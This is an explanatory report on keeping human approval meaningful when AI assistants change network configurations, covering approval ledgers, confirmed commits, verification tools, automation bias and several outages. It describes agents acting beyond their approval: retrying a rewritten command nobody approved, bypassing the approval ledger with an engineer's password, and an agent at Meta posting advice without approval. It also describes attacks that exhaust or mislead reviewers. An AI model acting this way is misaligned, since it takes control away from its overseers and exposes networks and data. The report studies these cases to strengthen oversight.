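Suppose the engineer approves the narrow deny at 4 p.m., and the maintenance window opens at 2 a.m. If the router then rejects a command and the assistant rewrites it and tries again, the assistant is using a version that may be fine but that nobody has approved.

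The network can also change while the commands stay the same. Some routers number their access rules, and the approved command might insert the deny as rule 15, above the permit at rule 20. If a colleague renumbers the list before the command runs, the permit could become rule 10, and the command would put the deny below it, where it has no effect. An approval should therefore cover both the exact commands and the network state the approver reviewed, and it should lapse if either changes.

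In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to enforce much of this. They point out that before AI agents, the person who approved a software change typically also held the login used to make it. Now the agent may hold the login while a person approves the change on another screen, so the agent can act without approval. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify what she approved.

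Their design takes the login away from the agent and gives it to a separate program, the adapter. When someone reviews an action, the system adds a record to a ledger, a list that it can extend but not rewrite. The record identifies the reviewer, the evidence on her screen and the version of the approval rules. It also contains a hash of the commands, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. Before it acts, the adapter checks that:

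1. the agent's actual path through the task included the required type of approval, since an approval on a different path does not count;
2. the decision used the same approval rules and the same state of the ledger that the system fixed when the task began;
3. the commands match the hash of the approved version, including any edits by the reviewer;
4. any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic rule that replaced a person's decision, meets conditions set in advance.

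If any check fails, the adapter does not act. In the hotel, the rewritten command would fail the third check and go back to the engineer.

The renumbered list would still get through, because the commands and the approval rules haven't changed. A network version would need a fifth check, in which the adapter reads the router's current access rules and refuses to make the change if they differ from the ones the engineer saw. The check could cover the devices that the change touches and the facts the approver relied on, such as the payment servers' addresses. It can't cover all of a large network, where something is always changing and no approval would last. A time limit on approvals would guard against some of the changes the check misses.

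Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of their design, but not on networks or in live use. They generated 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong type of approval, or an approval that covered only some of the possible paths. Their software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about software changes, translations and writing suggestions. The rebuilt hash matched wherever the original text survived. These results show that the bookkeeping works, but not whether an agent could get around the adapter.

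The past decisions also show the risk of reusing approvals to save time. A system that skipped a review only when the new case exactly matched an old one on a chosen set of details would have avoided 0.9% of the software reviews and 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the skipped writing reviews, the reused decision differed from the one the person had made. Under a rule that skipped short, supposedly low-risk translations, the decision differed from the human one in roughly 63% of the extra cases skipped.

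A disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since people may make different choices about the same sentence. But two cases can match on every recorded detail and differ in one that nobody recorded. A rule that was harmless in one hotel could cut off a card reader in another. Network changes are probably more like software changes than writing suggestions. If so, exact matches would be rare and reuse would save little work.

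The design depends on the adapter being the only way to make the change. If the assistant can also log in to the router with the engineer's password, it can bypass the ledger. The record proves that someone approved these commands, but not that approving them was the right decision.

### Where Confucius and OSS-GPT place the check

*Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a system in use at Meta that represents each task as a graph of connected steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has run for two years and supports more than 60 applications. Confucius builds its graphs largely from Meta's existing procedures and tools, and it verifies and validates the workflow before any operation that may change the network. This validation does not necessarily include an engineer's approval, but the language model still has no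 authority of its own to commit a change.

OSS-GPT is an experimental system from EURECOM, a French research institute, for managing mobile networks. One AI agent, the Planner, chooses operations one at a time, and another, the Executor, carries them out through the network's management software. The system can read information freely, but it requests the user's approval through a human validation tool before it creates, modifies or deletes anything.

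Requiring approval for changes but not for reads is easy to understand and catches every direct change. It is also crude, because creating a test service and deleting a live one each need one approval from the same user. Users can also switch off the approval tool to let the system run autonomously.

Approving one operation at a time makes it hard to judge the whole change. Mekrache, Ksentini and Verikoukis (2025), in *DEMO*, show how OSS-GPT handles a request to install a monitoring application. It creates an empty service, generates a description of the application, then adds the application to the service. With validation on, the user would have to approve the empty service before the description of its contents existed. Longer tasks make this worse, and OSS-GPT also makes more mistakes on them. In tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, it fulfilled nearly every request that needed fewer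 than four operations but only 80% of those that needed seven. It would be better to show the user the full plan for approval first, then ask again if the plan changes.

A more serious weakness of OSS-GPT is that it relies on a language model, the Executor, to request approval. The Executor calls the validation tool before it calls the program that makes the change. If it skipped validation, the published design has no separate barrier to stop the change. The adapter in *Guarded Commits* is safer in this respect because it does not act without a valid record, whatever the agent does.

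### One approver, two or none

An operator that reviewed every change as carefully as the riskiest one would soon have a long queue. Cui and colleagues propose giving each change a risk level based on its scope of impact, the type of operation, how sensitive the affected policies are, the confidence score and how often operators have had to roll changes back. They insist that a person have the final say on high-impact changes, but they leave open when a second approver is necessary. A reasonable division might look like this:

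| Change | Approvers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the text label on a port | None | Labels don't affect traffic, and software can confirm that nothing else changed |
| Add the narrow deny at the hotel | One, who knows the hotel | It affects one site and is easy to remove |
| Delete a filter that keeps routes out of the core | Two, from different teams | It could stop every service and lock out the engineers |

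A good record alone doesn't justify skipping approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require any rule for automatic approval to specify which changes it covers, what the software checks, which errors it would miss and how to undo the result. In their example, software changes that affect only documentation can skip review, but those that affect logins or encryption cannot.

A second approver helps only if she is likely to notice things the first would miss. Suppose each approver misses one harmful change in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they could miss the same one in five, and the second approval would only add delay. Xona Partners recommends that engineering, operations and project management all help audit configuration changes, and that equipment makers join when a change affects the core.

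The Rogers deletion got none of this extra scrutiny because it was rated "low". According to Xona Partners' detailed account, the rating fell from "high" to "medium" and then "low" as earlier phases succeeded. Xona Partners relied mainly on information from Rogers, but Rogers had little reason to make itself look worse on this point.

Five successful phases were poor evidence about the sixth. Even if all six had been equally risky, a failure rate as high as 45% would produce five successes in a row about one time in 20. The sixth was also riskier, because it removed a protection that the earlier phases had left in place. And a change may be called a success only because nobody has noticed a problem yet. Rogers had marked another change "Completed – No Issues" shortly before the deletion, then suspected that change of causing the outage.

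The draft's use of rollback history could repeat this mistake. Frequent rollbacks are a good reason to review the next change more closely, but having few rollbacks is a much weaker reason to review it less. For instance, nobody would roll back the hotel's late deny, because they wouldn't notice that it did nothing. Using the confidence score as a risk factor has a similar flaw, since an assistant that overrates its work would get less scrutiny.

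Cui and colleagues do not specify how to weigh these factors. A safer method would set a minimum risk level from the type of command and the scope of impact, then let history and the confidence score raise that level but not lower it. More routine work would then need review. An operator could make an exception for nearly identical changes, such as adding the hundredth office from the same template, because the first 99 are evidence about how the next will go.

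After the outage, Rogers replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have rated the deletion "high" because it belongs to a "restricted" type of change, which needs a stricter audit and approval from the company's technical hierarchy. Laboratory testing can now lower a change's rating, which makes more sense than counting earlier successes because a test is evidence about the change under review. Xona Partners still warns that the new algorithm is complex and that only practice will show how well it works.

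## Automatic checks, stopping and undoing a change

The engineer who approves the hotel's narrow deny rule can't work out by hand where every packet will go, and she may be asleep when the rule takes effect. She depends on software to check the rule beforehand and a way to stop or reverse it if it does harm.

### Checking the form of a change

Many routers let other software read and change their settings through a standard protocol called NETCONF. The settings must fit a data model written in a language called YANG. *RFC 7950* (Bjorklund, 2016), the YANG standard, lists what makes a configuration valid. Each value must have the right type and fall within its permitted range. Required entries must be present, and a setting that refers to another must point to one that exists. The model's designers can also add their own "must" rules about how settings relate.

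In the hotel, validation would reject the address 10.50.8.300, because no part of an IPv4 address can exceed 255. Cui and colleagues require every change to pass YANG validation before it enters the approver's queue, and their framework returns any errors to the assistant so it can try again. This spares the approver from reading broken commands, but it doesn't help her choose between the three versions of the deny rule, because all three would pass.

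A valid request can also cause changes that it doesn't state. Some settings in a YANG model are alternatives, and when a request creates one, the router deletes the other. The assistant's commands may not mention this deletion, so the approver should see the difference between the complete configurations before and after the change.

### Limiting what the assistant can change

Permissions limit the damage from a bad change even if the approver misses it. *RFC 8341* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines the access control model for NETCONF. An administrator puts users into groups and writes rules about which settings each group may create, read, update or delete, and which operations it may execute. By default, users can read settings but not change them. Cui and colleagues suggest registering each AI agent as a separate user. An administrator could then allow the hotel's assistant to edit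 only the guest access list, so it could not delete a routing filter or create a login.

All three versions of the deny rule are edits to that list, so permissions can't distinguish between them either. A user also needs no permission for settings that change as a side effect of a permitted edit, such as the deleted alternative above. Limiting what an assistant can write is a good safeguard, but it can make mistakes if it can read only part of the configuration. When a user asks for settings it may not read, the router omits them from its reply without notice, so an assistant might conclude that no rule about the payment servers exists and write one that conflicts with it.

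The model also covers only NETCONF and its web-based counterpart, RESTCONF. If the assistant can log in and type ordinary commands, the operator has to restrict those separately. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), guidance from an alliance of mobile operators, recommends granting an agent access just before a task and letting that access expire soon afterward.

### Calculating where traffic can go

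An engineer could test the deny rule by trying to reach one payment server from one guest's phone. That would test only one of almost 16.8 million pairs of addresses, because the guest network has 65,536 addresses and the payment network has 256, and each pair can use many port numbers. Verification tools consider every combination. Batfish, a widely known open-source tool, reads the routers' configuration files, models how the routers would behave and calculates which packets can reach which destinations. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* that it can analyse networks with thousands of devices within minutes.

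The engineer could check whether any guest can reach a payment server and whether every guest can reach the login page. If the narrow deny rule passes both tests, she has a proof, but it covers only the network model and the conditions she specified.

One of those conditions is which links are working. In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (2017), Beckett, Gupta and colleagues pointed out that each run of Batfish examines one state of the network. Suppose the hotel has a backup router that carries guest traffic only when the main one fails, and the assistant changed only the main one. A run with every link up would show that the payment servers were protected, but they would be exposed the first time the main router failed. Beckett and colleagues built Minesweeper, a tool that covers all the possible states, though they describe scaling it as the main difficulty.

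The model may also be wrong about the routers. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from production routers (*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, 2025). It could not read any of them because they all used features it did not support. Over seven years, Batfish's users had also filed more than 800 issues about its model and its reading of configurations. In some of these, the tool produced an answer that differed from what a real router did, which is more worrying than failing to read a file.

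Krentsel and colleagues were arguing for a different method, and Google's network is unusually complicated. A hotel's access list is much closer to what Batfish does well. Even so, *Validating the validator* (2020), by Batfish's developers, also calls accurate prediction from configurations "super challenging".

Even a perfect model of this kind wouldn't cover every fault. Asadli and colleagues note that analysing configurations can't diagnose transient faults, such as a brief loop while routers adjust to a change, or performance faults, such as a link that is connected but too slow.

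### Testing on a copy of the network

A digital twin is a software copy of a network that the operator keeps up to date with the real one. The most faithful twins are emulations that run the manufacturers' own router software. Krentsel and colleagues propose loading the new configuration into an emulation, waiting for the routes to settle, then checking the result with Batfish. Starting the emulation takes from a few minutes to tens of minutes, but later changes are much quicker.

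Emulation can reveal quirks that a general model leaves out, such as how Cloudflare's router in Miami interpreted the word "internal". It can also expose problems between different manufacturers' equipment. On Google's network, one make of router sent an unusual but valid route announcement, and another make's routing software crashed while reading it.

*Self-evolving network verifiers* describes an emulated copy of a network as exact for one concrete environment, but warns that router behaviour can change even between minor software releases. The copy must therefore run the same version as the real router. It also lacks the real hardware, so a test on a large server might not reproduce a memory shortage like the one that brought down Rogers's core. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) find that more faithful copies can usually cover less of the network, with a laboratory of physical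 routers being the most faithful and the smallest.

Outshift, part of the equipment maker Cisco, reports that a routine change at the Swiss operator Swisscom passed all the standard laboratory tests and then caused an outage. The two companies later recreated the change in a digital twin, which flagged the error. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the team already knew which change had caused the outage. Auge and colleagues, from the same two companies, report that their system detected every error in its test scenarios, typically in six or seven minutes. The scenarios were synthetic changes and past incidents, so this result is weak evidence that the system would detect faults nobody has thought of.

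A digital twin of the hotel's network would show the narrow deny rule working as intended. But it would repeat any error in the inventory, and it would not show what the pool bar's card reader is for.

### Applying the change in stages

Suppose the hotel belongs to a chain of 40 hotels that all need the same rule. The maintenance company should apply it at two hotels first and agree in advance what to measure, for how long, and what result will halt the rollout. It might count successful guest logins and card payments for a day, and have software stop the rollout if either falls more than 10% below the same day a week earlier. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a tired engineer can usually find a reason to ignore a drop.

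These measurements would not catch the deny rule placed too late in the list to have any effect, because logins and payments would stay normal. The company also has to test whether the rule blocks guests by trying to reach a payment server from a guest's phone.

A small first stage can miss a rare problem. If two of the 40 hotels have a card reader on the guest Wi-Fi, a random choice of two hotels will miss both about 90% of the time. A random choice of ten would still miss both 56% of the time, so the company has to keep watching for problems in the later stages. Staging also relies on the harm staying near the change, which is a reasonable assumption for a hotel's access list but not for a filter that protects the core of a national network.

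### A change that reverses itself

*RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) describes a NETCONF safeguard for activating changes, called a confirmed commit. The assistant's edits first go into a candidate configuration, a draft on the router that doesn't affect traffic. A commit makes the draft active, and if the router can't apply all of it, it must leave the active configuration unchanged. A confirmed commit also starts a timer, which is 600 seconds by default. If no second commit confirms the change before the timer runs out, the router automatically restores the old configuration.

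The table shows three ways this could go if the change takes effect at 2 a.m.

| Time | Narrow deny | Broad deny | Mistake that blocks the engineer's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Router applies the change and starts the timer | Router applies the change and starts the timer | Router applies the change and starts the timer |
| 2:02 | Test phone opens the login page but can't reach a payment server | Test phone can't open the login page | Engineer loses contact with the router |
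| 2:04 | Engineer confirms, and the rule stays | Engineer cancels, and the router restores the old rules | Engineer can't send anything |
| 2:10 | No further action | No further action | Router restores the old rules, if it hasn't already |

In the last case, the router may restore the old configuration before 2:10, because it must also do so if it restarts or if the session that sent the change ends. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* also describes using the timer to regain access to a router after a change has cut it off.

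If the engineer does not approve a change, the network stays as it is. After an ordinary commit, the new configuration stays in place if she does nothing, even if she has lost contact with the router. After a confirmed commit, the router restores the previous configuration if she does nothing for ten minutes, though this may not undo the change's other effects. By Baum and Laux's test, she remains in the loop for those ten minutes.

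This works only if the assistant can't confirm its own change. The standard lets the program that starts a confirmed commit set a token, so a different session can confirm it. In the design from *Guarded Commits*, the adapter could start the commit, keep the token and send the confirmation only after the engineer has seen the test results. With a token, the change stays in place if the session is lost, so to undo it the engineer would have to cancel the commit or wait for the timer to run out. The adapter should also refuse new edits until the change is confirmed, because the standard allows a confirming commit to include additional changes. It should limit extensions too, since each further confirmed commit restarts the timer.

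Restoring the configuration doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. Guests may have been offline for ten minutes. If a mistake exposed the payment servers, somebody may have already copied card data. Routers elsewhere may have crashed or passed on bad routes. Restoring the configuration can also erase a colleague's unrelated edits to the same router, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration before making the change.

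Some harm appears only after the engineer has confirmed the change, when the timer can no longer undo it. Staff at the pool bar might open at noon and find that the card reader doesn't work. Someone then has to reverse the change by hand. Removing the single rule is usually safer than reloading the whole configuration from before 2 a.m., which would also discard every other change made since.

Some routers keep a separate configuration for starting up, so after confirming the new rules, the engineer also has to copy them into that configuration. If she forgets, a power cut months later could bring back the old rules and let guests reach the payment servers again.

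### Stopping an assistant partway

Suppose the assistant has to move the deny above the permit on a router that can only add rules at the end of the list. It deletes the permit, adds the deny and then adds the permit again. Many routers block any traffic that no rule permits, so guests lose access to the login page if someone stops the assistant after the first command, even though it would have finished a second later.

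A change to several devices has the same problem. Enns gives the example of a virtual private network (a private connection across shared equipment), whose settings must match on every router involved. If only some routers have the new settings, the service may fail later, when another setting refers to the missing ones. By contrast, an operator can safely add a time server to routers one by one and retry any that fail.

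Besides ending the program, a stop control must prevent new commands, deal with those that routers have already received, and leave the network in a state that engineers understand. NGMN requires a "kill-switch" to start an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including the logs. An engineer should be able to trigger it by hand, and software should trigger it when a measurement crosses a set limit or an agent starts behaving erratically. Engineers need the logs to find out which commands took effect before they can repair anything.

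When an engineer uses NETCONF's command to end another user's session, Enns requires the router to restore the old configuration only if a confirmed commit is in progress. Otherwise, the earlier changes stay in place. Bierman and Bjorklund also specify that routers refuse this command by default. Unless an administrator has given the engineer permission beforehand, her stop button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

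To reduce the number of points where a change can get stuck partway, the assistant should put all its edits to a single router into one commit, which takes effect completely or not at all. For several routers, Enns recommends locking them all, saving each configuration, and loading and validating the new settings on every router before activating them on any. If a later step fails, the operator can restore every router. He considers a complete guarantee across many devices too expensive, so the plan should also identify where it is safe to stop.

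An orderly shutdown must not depend on the assistant's cooperation. If an attacker has taken control of the assistant, every further command it issues is dangerous, so separate software should cut off its access at once and handle the cleanup.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day, in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*, that the command was part of routine maintenance. It was meant to assess the available capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres, but it took down every connection. Facebook had an audit tool to block such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through. The company declined to say more about the tool when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked.

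A second safeguard made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into addresses, stop announcing their own location when they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a fault. But with the whole backbone down, all the name servers did this, and nobody on the internet could find Facebook even though the servers were still running.

The engineers could not connect through the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of their diagnostic tools had also failed because they relied on the name servers. The company sent people to the data centres, where strong physical security slowed them down. Once the backbone was working, the engineers still couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden rise could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Earlier drills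 had taught the staff how to restore the load gradually.

A confirmed commit timer on each router might have reversed the fault without anyone needing access. But this reverses only configuration changes, and Facebook has not disclosed whether its command changed the configuration.

The outage shows that engineers need a separate route to the equipment, and that this route can fail too. Facebook's failed for reasons the company did not explain, while Rogers's management network depended on the core that had crashed. The route has to work when the main network, its name servers and its central login system are all down. For the hotel, this could be a modem on a different carrier's network, attached directly to the router, with an address and password that the engineer has stored offline. She should test it by disconnecting the main link and logging in. The assistant should not have the password,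 because one mistake by the assistant could then close both routes.

### Whether good checks make review unnecessary

Krentsel and colleagues write that Google sends thousands of configuration changes a day to its long-distance network. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 of them would take 167 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. Software can check every change with the same care, and it is better suited than human reviewers to finding small errors with large effects. In the broken networks that Asadli and colleagues used, the faults affected less than 1% of the configuration lines on average but violated up to half of the network's requirements. A human approver may seem to add only delay if software catches most errors and a timer undoes many of the faulty changes that remain.

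Automatic checks compare a change with requirements that someone has to supply. Krentsel and colleagues note that generating configurations automatically doesn't eliminate errors in what the operator asked for. An AI system that also writes the tests can hide such an error. In Auge and colleagues' system, agents derive the test plan from the description of the change. If an agent took "guest network" to include the staff Wi-Fi, its tests could pass a change that blocked staff as well as guests. The checking software can also have bugs, as Facebook found.

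The people who approve changes often don't know about the pool bar's card reader either. When the requirements are on record and the change is easy to reverse, operators can reasonably rely on automatic checks. Human approval is worth the delay when the approver knows something the tests leave out, or when a mistake could destroy the means of undoing it. The approver may contribute most by checking the list of tests for gaps instead of reading the commands.

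## When human approval is only nominal

Suppose the hotel's maintenance company has given its engineer a good screen, a timer that reverses unconfirmed changes and a spare route to the router. She can still approve a harmful change because she is tired, or because the last 200 changes were fine. Her approval is then nominal, but the company's records will look the same as if she had checked every line.

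### Four tests for an approver

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge, includes knowing what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Self-control means the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

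The definitions are deliberately vague because the overseer of a factory robot needs different powers from the overseer of a university admissions tool. The definitions might become the following questions for the engineer who reviews the hotel's access rule.

| Condition | Question about the approver | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | If she rejects the change, does it stay off the router? | The assistant tries again under another login |
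| Epistemic access | Can she name the services that would lose access, and say how she knows? | She can only repeat the assistant's summary |
| Self-control | Can she give this request as much attention as the first one of her shift? | It is her fortieth request tonight, and alarms are sounding |
| Fitting intentions | Can she reject the change at 3 a.m. without penalty? | Her manager counts rejected changes as delays |

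The company can test whether the approver's decisions have any effect. One night, she rejects a harmless change without warning anyone, and in the morning somebody checks whether it reached the router.

The question about penalties belongs under intentions because Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive. If an operator can stop a change by rejecting it but is reprimanded for doing so, she has causal power and a reason not to use it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let bad outputs through to avoid explaining themselves. Only a manager can remove such a penalty, because it isn't a technical fault that an engineer could repair, like a reject button that does nothing.

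A lack of real choice may also weaken the other conditions. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than people who had one. An approver who believes a network change will go ahead whatever she does may likewise stop treating the decision as hers.

Human approval can be more or less effective, depending on the job. The same engineer might be a good approver for a single hotel's access list but only a nominal one for a filter in the core of a national network.

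### Why careful review doesn't last

An approver may pass all four tests in her first week and fail them six months later, largely because the assistant is usually right.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two overlapping problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it sets in when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the engineer overlooks the hotel's late deny rule because the assistant gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to repair a router that isn't broken.

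Both experts and beginners showed complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second approver does not necessarily prevent it. Complacency is likely during a night shift in an operations centre, because the same engineer may be watching alarms, answering the phone and approving changes.

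It is hard to stay alert for rare errors. Suppose one in 200 of the assistant's changes is harmful and the engineer reviews 20 a day. She will meet a harmful change about once every ten working days, and nearly all her checks will find nothing. If a better assistant cuts the rate to one in 2,000, the gap grows to about 100 working days. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well. However, an approver who does this won't be looking when the system fails.

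Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. That figure doesn't apply directly to an approver, who has to respond to each request. Her remark about logbooks is more relevant. Plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approvers could just as easily type "checked, OK" in a compulsory comment box without noticing what they are approving.

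Automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people the parts that its designers could not automate. Bainbridge's central irony is that operators then get less practice, yet need more skill than normal running requires, because they have to step in when something unusual has happened. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. An engineer who has written access lists for ten years will probably see at once that a deny placed below a broad permit does nothing, but someone who has only ever approved them may not.

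Bainbridge also noticed that operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a plant to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. to approve a change has had no time to get a feel for the network, and if customers are offline, she has a strong reason not to take any.

A high volume of requests also wears reviewers down. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.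 In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Most approval prompts in current products have that second fault. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that these prompts typically show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside the script. The network equivalent might be "apply template guest-v7", where the approver can't see what the template contains.

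Even the full command may not be enough for a person to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. The pool bar's card reader is an example, since an approver could not learn about it from the deny rule.

Approvers who can't easily check a change tend to rely on the assistant's explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Anchoring may be part of the reason. Sterz and colleagues describe how people who have already seen a system's answer notice the evidence that agrees with it. An engineer who has read the assistant's explanation that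 a change "blocks guests from the payment servers" will look for the line that does this and stop checking once they find it.

An attacker could exploit nominal approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that exhaust reviewers with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

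### How often reviewers approve something dangerous

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the rest (86.4%).

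Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may also reflect which testers get that far, since those who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth request sooner.

Anthropic tested a remedy that takes most of these decisions away from people. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

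Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify a new default setting. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. A working engineer would probably do better on her own network, but she would have to do several times better to be a dependable safeguard. The testers also had reason to be more careful than usual, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include most changes to a live network.

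Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject 39%. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they show that users are reading the plans. This is one reason to ask a network engineer to approve one complete change instead of a series of commands.

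Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Reviewers can miss faults even when they do look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a smaller, controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An engineer makes the same mistake if she pings the hotel's router after the change, gets a reply and concludes that the late deny rule is working.

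The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Even in this simple task, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This is evidence against approval screens that make rejecting a change harder than approving it.

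Doctors, who train for years and know the harm a mistake can do, are also vulnerable, so indifference alone may not explain the testers' results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

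| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Wrong advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate than when they worked unaided.

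### From coding and medicine to networks

No published experiment appears to have measured how often network engineers approve harmful network changes. The results above are therefore indirect evidence, and network engineers have some advantages as reviewers. Under ordinary change control, they see far fewer requests than people using coding agents. They also know the network, have a maintenance window to plan for, and work with colleagues who will find out if they break something.

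Other differences make the network engineer's task harder than the radiologists'. A radiologist can see the whole mammogram on the screen, while a change to one router may cause damage in another city. The suggestions shown to the radiologists were also wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which is often enough to make an alert person suspicious. A good configuration assistant will be wrong much less often, so its approvers will get fewer reminders to check. Short coding tasks with planted defects, such as those in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), also differ greatly from an outage at night.

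In the closest published study, *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to assess rules that language models had written for intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic for signs of attack. Like access rules, these rules have a strict syntax and can be syntactically valid but still wrong. The experts found them only partly fit for use. Many were too general, and 12% of cases contained invented or faulty logic. The experts saw the models as an aid to drafting and checking rules rather than as independent authors.

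This shows that specialists can find fault with machine-written rules when asked to, but not how many faults they would find on a busy shift. The ten people who volunteered, out of 137 contacted, are also likely to be unusually interested in the subject. And because Di Filippo and colleagues judged the rules by the experts' opinions, the study can't show which errors the experts missed.

In the ShowNet trial in Tokyo, Nakamura and Eguchi observed network engineers at work and measured how helpful they found a chatbot's responses. The engineers rated 389 of its 4,007 responses and marked 68.1% of those as helpful, but an engineer who believed a wrong answer could have marked it as helpful too. The rate for troubleshooting was lower, at 58.7%. In one case, the chatbot listed support tickets that did not exist.

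The evidence from medicine and coding gives an operator no grounds to assume that competent, well-meaning people will catch most errors, which is the assumption an approval step usually rests on. However, the operator can't take 13.6% as an estimate for its own approvers.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed bad advice from an in-house AI agent. A software engineer had asked the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, first reported the incident.

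The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee then acted on the advice, and for nearly two hours sensitive company and user data was open to employees not authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data.

According to Futurism, Meta also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, as a disclaimer in the post's footer stated. Meta presumably meant to reassure people, but these facts show how little protection a human intermediary gives. The data was exposed even though a person made the change and the post was labeled as coming from a bot.

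Restricting the agent's access to the affected systems would not have prevented this, because the employee already had the access needed to make the change. A review by the first engineer before the answer was posted might have helped, but only if they had spotted the mistake. The missing safeguard was a check on the change itself, whoever made it. A network operator could add such a check by subjecting commands that an engineer copies from a chatbot to the same permissions, reachability tests and rollback timer as commands that an assistant submits directly.

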